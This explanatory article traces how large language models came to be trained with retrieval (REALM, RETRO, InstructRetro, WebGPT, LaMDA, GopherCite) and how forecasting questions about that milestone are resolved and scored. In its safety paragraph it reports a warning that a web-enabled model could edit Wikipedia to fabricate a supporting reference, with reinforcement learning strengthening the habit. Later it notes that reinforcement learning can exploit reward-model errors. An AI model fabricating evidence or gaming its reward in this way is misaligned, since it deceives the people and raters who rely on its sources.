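# Forecasting when language models above 100 billion parameters would be trained to use external retrieval, and how such questions are judged

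## What is the milestone, and why would anyone forecast it?

A retrieval-augmented language model looks up text in an outside source, such as a stored collection of documents or a web search engine, and draws on what it finds when it writes. The milestone is the first time a developer trains a language model of at least 100 billion parameters to use information retrieved from outside its weights, and the forecasting question is when that will happen.

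In 2020 the largest language models did not use retrieval, and the models that did were hundreds of times smaller, so answering the question required a forecast. By 2026 much of the question is about what has already happened, and the answer depends on what "train to use" means.

### Parameters, training and retrieval

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It calculates these probabilities using stored numbers called parameters or weights, and training adjusts those numbers to improve the predictions. Developers usually describe a model's size by its number of parameters.

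Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The developer takes a very large body of text, hides part of it, has the model guess the hidden part, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a sentence about British money with the word "pound" blanked out. A model that fills the blank correctly has learned a fact as well as some grammar. GPT models learn in much the same way, except that the hidden part is always the next token. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

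A language model stores the facts it learns in its weights, which don't change after training. If someone asks a model without search who won an election last week, it will probably still give a fluent answer, perhaps naming whoever held the office when the developer gathered the training text. With search, the surrounding software queries a search engine and gives the model the text of a news page from the results along with the question, so the model only has to find the winner's name in that text.

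The milestone concerns how a developer trains the model, which that example doesn't show. A programmer can add search to a finished model by pasting retrieved text into its prompt, without changing its weights. A developer can also train the model to use search, adjusting the weights so that it learns to write useful queries or to rely on a retrieved page over outdated memory.

Whether a model is above 100 billion parameters can also depend on which parameters are counted. A dense model uses all its parameters to process every token, while a mixture-of-experts model is divided into sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. According to Stanford's CS324 course on large language models, Google's GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model from 2021, has 1.2 trillion parameters in total, but only about 95 billion are active for any one token, so it passes the threshold only if all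 its parameters are counted.

### Two separate lines of work

GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) listed it as the largest known dense language model and noted that its predecessor GPT-2, at 1.5 billion, was more than 100 times smaller. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes rapid growth in earlier models, from 100 million parameters through 1.5, 8 and 11 billion to 17 billion just before GPT-3. GPT-3 answered from its weights without searching, and its web training text came from crawls made between 2016 and 2019.

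Research on retrieval used much smaller models. REALM, from Google, had 330 million parameters and searched Wikipedia during pretraining. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built RAG, whose text generator had 400 million parameters. They fine-tuned a model that others had pretrained, together with a component that searched 21 million Wikipedia passages. Including its search networks, RAG had well under a billion parameters.

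Brown and colleagues describe RAG's search index as having 15.3 billion parameters. These are the numbers in the stored vectors that represent the Wikipedia passages, and Lewis and colleagues kept them fixed throughout fine-tuning. They are not weights of the language model, so a count for the milestone should leave them out.

Both groups tested their models on the same sets of factual questions, so their scores can be roughly compared. Each score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. T5 is a Google model without retrieval.

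| Model | Parameters | Retrieval | Preparation for the test | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | no | examples in the prompt | 29.9 | 41.5 | 71.2 |
| T5 | 11 billion | no | fine-tuning | 34.5 | 37.4 | 50.1 |
| RAG | 0.4 billion (writing part) | yes | fine-tuning | 44.5 | 45.5 | 68.0 |
| REALM | 0.33 billion | yes | fine-tuning | 40.4 | 40.7 | not reported |

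RAG beat GPT-3, a model more than 400 times its size, on two of the three sets. The comparison somewhat favors RAG, because Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned it on each task, while Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 only some examples in its prompt. Comparing REALM with T5 is fairer, since both were fine-tuned. REALM still beat T5 with about a thirtieth of the parameters, even though T5's pretraining included extra reading-comprehension data.

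*Current Limitations of Language Models: What You Need is Retrieval* (Komatsuzaki, 2020) made an early argument for joining the two lines in September 2020, four months after the GPT-3 paper. It reviewed the known ways of getting more performance from a given amount of computing. One was to let the model read longer stretches of text at once. Komatsuzaki objected that this does nothing for the first thousand or so tokens of a document, and that the average web page in the training sets of the day was only about that long. Recurrence, in which the model carries a memory from one stretch of text to the next, had mostly the same weakness.

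Adding parameters helps with those early tokens, because a larger network retains more of its training data. But Komatsuzaki pointed to question-answering results in which much smaller models with retrievers outscored large ones. Fusion-in-Decoder, a retrieval model from 2020, scored 51.4 on Natural Questions and 80.1 on TriviaQA, against 29.9 and 71.2 for GPT-3. So scale alone was not enough, and a large model should have a retriever too. A retriever could in principle let a model draw on its entire training set while predicting a single passage. It could also find the worked examples that people were then choosing by hand for GPT-3's prompts. The paper ends with a design for training a retriever and a next-token model together, which Komatsuzaki offered as speculation.

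The paper predicts a direction but gives no date, size or probability. Its evidence comes largely from factual questions, where looking things up helps most. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024) reports only marginal gains from retrieval on reasoning tasks, and according to the Stanford course notes, it is unclear whether retrieval models match the general abilities of a dense model. A forecaster in 2020 had good reason to expect retrieval to spread in question answering, but less reason to expect it in the pretraining of the largest general-purpose models.

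### Reasons for wanting a date

The most obvious gain from retrieval is fresher knowledge. *Information Retrieval Meets Large Language Models* (2023), a report by Chinese search researchers, lists the fixed training corpus among the inherent limits of language models, because what a model has stored can be incomplete, out of date or wrong. Correcting it through more training costs money, whereas anyone who maintains a document store can replace a page. Lewis and colleagues report that swapping RAG's document index updated the model's knowledge. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) still gives expensive updates and hard-to-trace knowledge as the problems that retrieval addresses.

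Tracing an answer to a retrieved passage matters because a reader can check the passage, which they can't do with a model's weights. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to operate a text-only web browser and required it to collect quotations as references, so that the people rating its answers could judge accuracy without researching each topic themselves. References do not guarantee truth, however. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to catch common misconceptions, the best WebGPT model gave true answers 75% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time.

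Cost is another motive for using retrieval. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), by Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind, described RETRO, a family of models of up to about 7 billion parameters trained with retrieval. On certain datasets, RETRO matched models without retrieval that had ten times as many parameters. This makes retrieval attractive, but it also weakens the case for building a retrieval model of 100 billion parameters if one of 10 billion will do the same job.

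Safety was another reason to forecast the milestone. Unlike a model that searches a frozen copy of Wikipedia, a model on the live web may be able to act as well as read. Nakano and colleagues warned that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning would tend to strengthen this behavior if the model happened to discover it. They thought the risk from WebGPT itself was very low. It could send queries to Bing, follow links, scroll, find text on a page and quote from it, but it had no way to fill in a form. Anyone worried about more capable successors had reason to ask how soon large models would be trained with web access, since that was roughly how long there was to prepare.

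### The parts of a forecasting question

Metaculus, an online platform where people give probabilities for future events, illustrates how such questions work. The most important part of a question is its resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine the answer. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract because they define what forecasters are predicting and how the platform will score them. The person or body that applies the criteria is called the resolver. Only administrators can resolve a question on Metaculus, though the platform names an individual or a small council to decide some important ones.

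Each question has an opening date, a closing date after which it accepts no new forecasts, and a resolution date, when the answer should be known. Forecasters give a single probability for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the milestone will occur before a stated day. If the question asks when the milestone will occur, they spread probability over a range of dates, often leaving some for dates after the last one shown.

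The platform then combines the forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Suppose five people put the chance at 20%, 35%, 40%, 60% and 90%, all on the same day. The median is 40%, and it stays there if the person at 90% moves to 99%.

Metaculus doesn't score forecasts on questions that it annuls or resolves as ambiguous. It resolves a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are known but the question is unclear, for instance because the criteria didn't cover the case that arose. Before April 2023, it called both outcomes "ambiguous". A question about retrieval is more likely to be annulled than resolved as ambiguous, because people may agree on what a developer did to a model but disagree on whether that counts as training the model to use retrieved information.

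For yes-or-no questions a common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Someone who gave the event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (Some writers add the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles these numbers.) For questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus community prediction averaged 0.108, about the same as putting 67% on the correct answer every time.

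Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports it can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% instead gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the platform bases its scores on a different proper rule, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. That rule penalizes confident errors much more heavily. A forecast of 99% that turns out wrong scores −4.6 and one of 99.9% scores −6.9, while the Brier score can never be worse than 1. The logarithmic rule also works for probability distributions over dates, whereas using the Brier score on a "when" question requires splitting it into yes-or-no questions with deadlines.

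### What "trained to use" can mean

*Information Retrieval Meets Large Language Models* groups methods for adding retrieval to a language model by whether it is added during pretraining, during fine-tuning, or around a finished model that outsiders can use only through its interface. The possible interpretations of the milestone divide in nearly the same way.

The strict reading requires retrieval during pretraining, as in REALM. The middle reading accepts retrieval at any stage of training, as long as the developer updates the model's weights on tasks that involve it, as with WebGPT. The loose reading accepts any large model that people use with retrieval, even if search was added by prompt or software and no weights were trained for it. This stretches the meaning of "trained" considerably, but a hastily written question could allow it. The milestone was reached around the end of 2021 on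 the middle reading, but it may not have been reached yet on the strict one.

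## How is retrieval built into a model's pretraining?

Under the strict reading, retrieved text must inform at least some of the billions of predictions a model makes during pretraining. The developer has to decide how to select that text and how to feed it into the network, and both steps must take little enough compute to repeat across an entire training set.

### REALM: learning what to look up

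Guu and colleagues split each prediction into two steps. Given a sentence x with some words blanked out, REALM picks a passage z from Wikipedia, then predicts the missing words y from the sentence and the passage together. The probability of the correct words is an average over all passages, weighted by how likely the retriever is to pick each one:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x,z) p(z|x)

The retriever supplies p(z|x). One network turns the sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) and another does the same for each passage. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results gives a relevance score, f(x,z), and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

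p(z|x) = exp f(x,z) / Σ_z′ exp f(x,z′)

A separate network, the reader, supplies p(y|x,z). It joins the sentence and the passage into one text and fills in the blank.

Nobody labels the right passages for the retriever. It learns from the prediction loss, −log p(y|x), which is large when the system gives the correct words a low probability. The retriever's weights affect this loss through p(z|x), so training can adjust them along with the reader's. Guu and colleagues derived the effect of one training step on a passage's relevance score. The step pushes the score up or down in proportion to

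r(z) = [p(y|x,z) / p(y|x) − 1] p(z|x)

The value r is positive when a passage makes the correct words more likely than the average passage does. Suppose the missing word in "the ___ at the top of the pyramid" is "pyramidion", and the retriever gives a passage on Egyptian kings a probability of 0.5, one on pyramidions 0.3 and one on quarries 0.2. The reader predicts the right word with probability 0.6 from the pyramidion passage and 0.1 from either of the others. The overall probability of the right word, p(y|x), is 0.05 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.25. This makes r +0.42 for the pyramidion passage, −0.30 for the kings and −0.12 for the quarries, so the retriever becomes more likely to pick the useful passage for similar sentences.

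Wikipedia yielded about 13 million passages, too many to read for every blank, so REALM used only eight candidates at a time, one of them an empty passage for blanks that needed no lookup. Finding the best candidates quickly requires an index of precomputed passage vectors, which go out of date whenever training changes the network that produces them. Guu and colleagues therefore ran a second job during training to rebuild the index about every 500 steps. When they rebuilt it 30 times less often, accuracy on the development set of Natural Questions fell from 38.2% to 28.7%.

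Training could also fail at the start, because an untrained retriever returns irrelevant passages, the reader learns to ignore them, and the retriever then gets no useful signal. To avoid this, Guu and colleagues first trained the retriever to match sentences to the documents they came from. They also blanked out names and dates, which usually take outside knowledge to restore. Blanking out random words instead cut accuracy from 38.2% to 32.3%.

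The best evidence that REALM's pretraining helped is a comparison with ORQA, an earlier retrieval system of the same size. Guu and colleagues fine-tuned REALM with the same data and settings as ORQA, so the main difference was REALM's pretraining. REALM scored 40.4% on the Natural Questions test set, compared with 33.3% for ORQA.

### RETRO: a fixed retriever and a much larger datastore

DeepMind's RETRO, from December 2021, kept its retriever fixed during training. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* argues that searching and updating an index during training severely limits the scale at which a system like REALM can operate. RETRO made its vectors with BERT, an existing Google language model, and kept BERT's weights frozen. Because the vectors never went out of date, the developers could calculate them once, look up the neighbors of every training passage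 in advance, and store the results with the training data.

RETRO splits each training text of 2,048 tokens into 32 chunks of 64. An entry in its datastore holds a chunk of some document, the 64 tokens that followed it there, and the chunk's BERT vector. For each chunk C of the training text, the system finds the entries N whose vectors are closest, using the squared distance

d(C,N) = ‖BERT(C) − BERT(N)‖²

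and retrieves two of them during training. It skips entries from the document that C comes from, since those could simply give away the next chunk.

The neighbors of one chunk help to predict the next. If the fifth chunk of an article describes beavers building a dam, the search may find two other accounts of beaver dams, and the model can consult both, including what came next in each, while it predicts the sixth chunk. The first chunk gets no help. Writing x_{u,i} for token i of chunk u and Ret(C) for the neighbors of C, the quantity that training maximizes is

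log p(X) = Σ_u Σ_i log p(x_{u,i} | all earlier tokens, Ret(C₁), …, Ret(C_{u−1}))

Retrieved text enters the network through chunked cross-attention. In attention, a language model processing one token weighs the other tokens by relevance and mixes in information from them. Cross-attention does the same with tokens from a second text. In RETRO, a small encoder first turns the neighbors into vectors. Then, at roughly every third layer of the main network, the tokens of each chunk attend to the neighbors of the previous chunk. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) explains that RETRO encodes each neighbor separately because the computation required for attention within a text grows with the square of its length. These additions raised the largest model from 7.0 to 7.5 billion parameters.

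Working with chunks also reduced storage. kNN-LM, an earlier method, stores a vector for every token and would need 15 terabytes for the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia, compared with 215 gigabytes for RETRO. This saving made a far larger datastore practical. RETRO searched 600 billion tokens during training and 1.75 trillion during DeepMind's evaluation, which the paper's abstract rounds to 2 trillion.

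The abstract also reports the result that drew the most attention. With 25 times fewer parameters, RETRO performed comparably to GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 on the Pile, a varied collection of text for testing language models. The detailed comparison covers AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1, which has 178 billion parameters, and DeepMind's own Gopher, which has 280 billion. It leaves out GPT-3 because both models outperformed GPT-3 on almost every part of the Pile. RETRO beat Jurassic-1 and Gopher on a majority of the test sets, but on mathematics problems and chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, it did no better than DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter model without retrieval.

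The gain from retrieval also stayed about constant as the models grew from 150 million to 7 billion parameters. That gave some reason to expect a similar gain in larger models, though 7 billion is far below 100 billion. RETRO did less well at question answering. After fine-tuning, it scored 45.5% on Natural Questions, well above the 30.4% of the model without retrieval but below the 51.4% that Fusion-in-Decoder had already reached.

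### How much of RETRO's gain was copying?

A model that searches trillions of tokens during a test may find the test text in its datastore. DeepMind removed training documents that closely resembled a test document, but documents that shared only some passages with one remained. The effect of this overlap is easiest to see on Wikitext103, a test made of Wikipedia articles. DeepMind trained a small model on Wikitext103, added retrieval to it, and changed only the datastore. The scores are perplexities, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

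| Datastore | Tokens searched | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| C4 (web pages) | 174 billion | 10.23 |
| one tenth of DeepMind's collection | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| DeepMind's whole collection | 1,792 billion | 3.92 |

A perplexity of 3.92 is implausibly good for a small model predicting unfamiliar prose. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* attributes the score partly to overlap with Wikitext103 that the filtering missed.

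To measure overlap with the training data, DeepMind cut the test texts into chunks of up to 64 tokens and found each chunk's ten nearest neighbors in that data. For each chunk, it took the longest run of tokens shared with any neighbor and divided the run's length by the chunk's length. A result of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means that the training data contains the whole chunk. Recalculating the scores on low-overlap chunks alone shows how much of the gain depends on copying.

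RETRO gained more from leaked text than the models without retrieval did, as expected of a system that can copy. But it kept an advantage even on chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with their neighbors, and the paper concludes that leakage explains only a modest fraction of the gains. DeepMind also tested RETRO on 23 Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited in September 2021, after it had collected its data, and retrieval helped at every model size. On Curation Corpus, where models predict summaries of news articles and no leakage should occur, RETRO was only slightly ahead.

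These checks are good evidence that RETRO does more than copy retrieved text, but they don't fully support the 25-fold figure. They measure overlap by shared runs of tokens, so they would miss a paraphrase or translation of the test passage. The analysis also compares RETRO with DeepMind's own models of similar size, so it shows that retrieval helps on fresh text but not whether a 7.5-billion-parameter model would still match Jurassic-1 there.

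### Adding retrieval late in pretraining

Training a 100-billion-parameter model from scratch with an unproven design is expensive and risky. DeepMind tried a cheaper method called "Retro-fitting", which added retrieval to models already pretrained without it. DeepMind froze the models' existing weights and trained only the new encoder and cross-attention layers, which make up less than 10% of the weights in the largest model. This took 3% as many training sequences as the original pretraining and came close to the performance of a RETRO model trained from scratch.

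The next models were only slightly larger than RETRO. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) describes RETRO-style models of up to 9.5 billion parameters and ordinary models, all pretrained on the same 330 billion tokens with the same schedule. Meta's Atlas had 11 billion parameters. In *Atlas*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) report that it scored over 42% on Natural Questions after training on only 64 example questions, 3 points more than a model with 540 billion parameters. Atlas's training with retrieval was very short, at most 327 million tokens.

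In *InstructRetro*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2024) started with a 43-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 1.1 trillion tokens without retrieval. They added RETRO's encoder and cross-attention, then continued pretraining for another 100 billion tokens while retrieving from a datastore of 1.2 trillion tokens. Nvidia released the resulting model, Retro 48B, which was then the largest language model pretrained with retrieval. Unlike DeepMind, Wang and colleagues also updated the original weights, because doing so had given better perplexity in a trial on a smaller model.

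The whole process took 2.58% more GPU hours than training the 43-billion-parameter model on the same 1.2 trillion tokens without retrieval. The increase was small partly because only the last twelfth of the tokens involved retrieval. If every token would otherwise take the same GPU time, retrieval added about 31% to the GPU hours for those tokens, and using it throughout would have added about 31% to the total.

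For a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues also trained the ordinary models on the extra 100 billion tokens, without retrieval. The retrieval models had clearly lower perplexity at every size, about as low as ordinary models with four times as many parameters, and the gap did not shrink between 8 and 48 billion parameters. The test text was a 1% sample kept out of both the training data and the datastore. Near-copies of held-out text can still remain in such a large collection, so some of the doubt about RETRO applies here too.

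That doubt applies less to the results on practical tasks. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both models to follow instructions and gave both the same retrieved or supplied passages in their prompts, so any difference should come from the earlier training. In relative terms, the model with retrieval in its pretraining scored 7% higher on average over eight short-answer and reading tests, 10% higher over four tests with longer answers, and 16% higher over three summarization tests. Natural Questions rose from 37.0 to 38.9 and TriviaQA only from 78.1 to 78.3, while NarrativeQA, which tests understanding of stories, rose from 53.9 to 60.0. Most of the average gain in summarization comes from a 39% gain on one set of government reports, while the other two tests gained less than 5%.

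Wang and colleagues then switched off the retrieval encoder and cross-attention in the finished model. The remaining 43 billion parameters did as well as the full 48 billion, and slightly better on the short-answer tests. The researchers suggest that pretraining with retrieval had made the main network better at using the text in its context. The encoder may have added nothing partly because they had left it off during instruction tuning, since they lacked good retrieved text to go with the examples.

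This makes the milestone harder to judge, because the trimmed model has the same architecture as an ordinary language model, and only its training record shows that it was pretrained with retrieval. Under the strict reading, Retro 48B meets the training condition if continued pretraining counts as pretraining, but it has less than half the required parameters.

### How much should a model memorize?

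*To Memorize or to Retrieve* describes the most systematic experiment on how much retrieval helps as models grow. The researchers pretrained models of 30 million, 136 million, 233 million, 728 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, and built datastores of up to 20 billion tokens from the same source. They used retrieval only at test time, by putting five passages in the prompt. The experiment therefore measures how much a datastore helps an ordinary pretrained model, but doesn't directly measure the effect of pretraining with one.

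They summarized the results in a formula for the loss on the correct answers to test questions. With N for parameters, D for pretraining tokens and R for datastore tokens, all in billions, it is

L = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + L₀ − C·N^(−δ)·(D/10N)^(−ζ)·log(1 + ηR)

The first three terms are the usual description of a model without retrieval, whose loss falls toward a floor L₀ as the model and its training data grow. The last term is the benefit of retrieval, and the other letters are constants fitted separately to each of nine benchmarks. If δ and ζ were zero, a given datastore would help every model equally. Both were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks, so small and lightly trained models gained the most. The formula's average error on held-out results was 6.29%.

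The pattern reversed for accuracy. On all six multiple-choice benchmarks that allowed a stable fit, larger and more heavily trained models gained more from retrieval. Retrieved text greatly raised the probability that small models gave to the correct answer, but in larger models it did more to lift that answer above the competing choices, which is what accuracy depends on. Someone arguing about models of 100 billion parameters could therefore cite the experiment for either side, though its largest model has less than a thirtieth as many parameters.

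In the median case, a datastore with one token per parameter brought 91% of the largest gain observed, and going up to 20 tokens per parameter added little. RETRO, by contrast, kept improving as its datastore grew from 4 billion tokens to 1.7 trillion. The two findings are compatible because RETRO was tested on predicting whole documents, and a bigger datastore is more likely to contain a similar or even identical passage. RETRO's full datastore also had over 200 tokens per parameter, far more than in the newer experiment.

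The researchers also compared datastores of unseen text with datastores of the model's own pretraining text. For models of 728 million parameters and up, the pretraining text gave 72–92% of the benefit of the unseen text. Models evidently don't retain all of their training text in a usable form. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion by letting models search their own pretraining data.

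Retrieval was a poor substitute for pretraining until a model had learned the basics, at about five pretraining tokens per parameter. Past that point, each token in the datastore saved more than one token of further pretraining. Building the datastore also takes computing, because a separate model, here one with 8 billion parameters, must turn all of its text into vectors. This took about 12 times as much computing as pretraining the smallest model, and about a quarter as much as pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers used one simple retrieval method throughout and caution that a better one might bring larger gains.

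### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Several recent projects train a model to write lookups into its own text as it generates it. The models in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) learn this from scratch on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The researchers annotated the text with database lookups, using special tokens to mark each query and the value returned. The database holds 54.6 million facts, each in three parts, such as a person, the relation "born in" and a city. If a query doesn't match an entry exactly, the system uses the nearest one, provided it is similar enough.

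*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced these written queries with vectors, so requests no longer have to fit a fixed form. During pretraining, the model learns to copy retrieved facts instead of storing them in its weights. At 360 million parameters, it had lower perplexity than models trained on 40 times as much data. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, it roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both are much more capable models in general, and the result mostly shows how much a good database can help a tiny model on factual recall.

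*Search From the Start* (2026) bears most directly on whether to include retrieval in pretraining or wait and teach a finished model to search. Its researchers added searches and their results to ordinary pretraining documents from Wikipedia and a collection of educational web pages, then trained models of 360 million to 3.3 billion parameters to predict the next token in this text. They also trained models without searches, using the same amount of computing, and afterwards fine-tuned both kinds on text with searches. The models pretrained with searches kept their lead after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning, at least with the one recipe they tried, did not fully make up for the missing pretraining.

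## How is a pretrained model taught to search?

Teaching a pretrained model to search takes very little compute compared with pretraining. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report in *LaMDA* that pretraining Google's largest LaMDA model, with 137 billion parameters, took 57.7 days on 1,024 chips. Fine-tuning, which included teaching the model to search, took 36 hours on 64 chips, or about 0.16% as many chip-hours. A developer who already has a large model can therefore meet the middle reading of the milestone without risking a new pretraining run.

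Training could adjust REALM's retriever along with its reader, but an outside developer can't train a commercial search engine this way. The developer instead trains the language model to write better queries, make better use of the results, or both.

### WebGPT: copying people as they browse

For WebGPT, from December 2021, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. At every step, the model received a written summary containing the question, the visible part of the current web page and a record of its past actions, and had to reply with a single browser command. For example, when asked why some words count as swearing, it might search for the phrase, open a radio station's page from the results, quote two sentences, go back and open another page.

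Each step began with a fresh prompt, so the summary was the model's only memory of earlier steps. When the model quoted a passage, the software saved it with the page's title and domain. Browsing ended when the model gave a stop command or reached a limit on actions or total quote length. The model then wrote its answer from the question and the saved quotes, and could no longer see pages it had read but not quoted.

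GPT-3 had never seen these commands, so people had to show it how to use them. Nakano and colleagues built a graphical version of the browser and paid contractors to answer questions with it. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The contractors produced 6,209 demonstrations, each taking about 15 minutes. In the first stage of training, called behavior cloning, the model learned to predict the command the contractor had given in each situation, through ordinary next-token training on the recorded demonstrations.

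Imitation alone is unlikely to make a model much better than the people it copies, so Nakano and colleagues also collected 21,548 comparisons. In each one, a contractor read two model-written answers to the same question, with their references, and chose the better one. This took about 10 minutes. The demonstrations and comparisons together took more than 5,000 hours of work, mostly by people with university degrees. Two contractors judging the same pair agreed only 73% of the time.

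### Using the comparisons

About 16,000 of the comparisons went into training a reward model, a second network that reads a question and a referenced answer and returns a score. Training sets the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts which answer a person will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

With equal scores the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points makes it 88%.

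OpenAI used this score in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scored each answer and the PPO (proximal policy optimization) algorithm adjusted the language model's weights. Training also included a penalty that grew as the model's word probabilities moved away from those of the behavior-cloned model. Without this penalty, the model can drift toward odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

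The other way was best-of-n selection, which does not change the model's weights. The behavior-cloned model answers the same question n times, and the system keeps the answer with the highest score. With the largest model and 64 attempts, people preferred the selected answer to a single behavior-cloned answer 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over selection alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that a system with 64 attempts can visit many more websites and judge them in hindsight, and that reinforcement learning may have exploited errors in the reward model more than selection did.

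The best WebGPT model therefore used behavior cloning and best-of-64 selection, with no reinforcement learning. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, counting ties as half. For a comparison with the top-voted Reddit answers, the researchers removed the citations and hired new raters with simpler instructions, who preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. The first result is more informative because the people and the model had the same browser and similar goals, though it compares one human attempt with the best of 64 model attempts.

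Human demonstrations also brought diminishing returns. Doubling their number raised the model's score by about 0.13 points, so by the formula above, people would prefer the improved model's answer only about 53% of the time. Doubling the full set again would have taken over 1,500 hours.

### LaMDA: checking a draft

Google's LaMDA, described in January 2022, was built for conversation. It first wrote a reply from its weights alone, then checked that draft using a search system, a calculator and a translator. Each text query went to all three tools, and LaMDA received whatever they returned. For example, the query "How old is Rafael Nadal?" returned "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35".

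To create training examples, crowdworkers read LaMDA's replies and looked for factual claims that went beyond common knowledge. They researched these claims with the same toolset and rewrote the replies to fit what they found, adding web addresses where needed. Thoppilan and colleagues collected 40,000 annotated turns of conversation this way, plus 9,000 turns labeled by whether the model had handled a query or revision correctly.

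Fine-tuning on this data taught the model two tasks. The first was to write a query based on the conversation and its draft reply. The second was to write either another query or a corrected reply once it also had the results. Queries began with "TS", for "toolset", and corrected replies began with "User", so the surrounding software could decide where to send the text from its first word alone. For example, if the draft said that Nadal was 31, the model could query his age and change the reply to 35.

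In one conversation, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and LaMDA drafted a reply saying she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This is implausible because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. The model searched for both names twice and found nothing to support the claim. Its final reply instead mentioned that Gascoigne had earlier practiced Japanese flower arrangement, and linked to a museum page.

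Among replies that made claims about the outside world, Thoppilan and colleagues measured the share supported by an authoritative source, which they called groundedness. The pretrained model scored 57.9%. Fine-tuning for conversational quality and safety raised this to 67.9%, and the final stage with the toolset raised it to 73.2%, so only about a third of the improvement came with search. They did not test a model that was merely prompted to use the toolset, so the 5.3-point gain from the last stage combines the effects of access to search and training in its use.

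Informativeness, the share of all replies that contain a supported claim about the world, rose more than groundedness in the last stage, from 50.5% to 62.3%. Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that made any claim about the world, supported or not, which rose from 74% to 85%. With the toolset, LaMDA made such claims more often, and a higher proportion of them were supported. It still made errors. For example, after correctly telling a user that Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, it added that he had brought back moon rocks.

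### GopherCite: quoting the evidence

DeepMind's GopherCite, from March 2022, was larger than either, with 280 billion parameters, but it did not learn to write queries. The software sent the user's question unchanged to Google and placed text from the resulting pages in the model's prompt. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained the model to answer from that text and quote a passage that supports the answer. GopherCite would therefore count under a question about training a model to *use* retrieved information, but not under one about training a model to *search*.

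Each response always gave the answer first, then the title of the source page, then a quotation. As the model wrote the quotation, the software could restrict it to exact text from the page, which ruled out invented quotes. But because the model had already written the answer, it chose its evidence to fit. Menick and colleagues note that the method does not guarantee that the quotation is the reason for the answer.

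To avoid the cost of human demonstrations, DeepMind had Gopher, the underlying model, write tens of thousands of answers after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Contractors picked out the good ones, and about 5,000 of these became the first training set. After only 60 steps of fine-tuning, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time even without the restriction. Contractors then compared pairs of answers, and DeepMind trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs. It used the reward model for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, as OpenAI had.

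Raters judged whether an answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. GopherCite's best versions met both conditions on 80% of a filtered set of questions from Natural Questions and 67% of one from ELI5. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when the system declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions where its best answer had the lowest reward score. The sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so the first two percentages have a margin of error of six or seven points.

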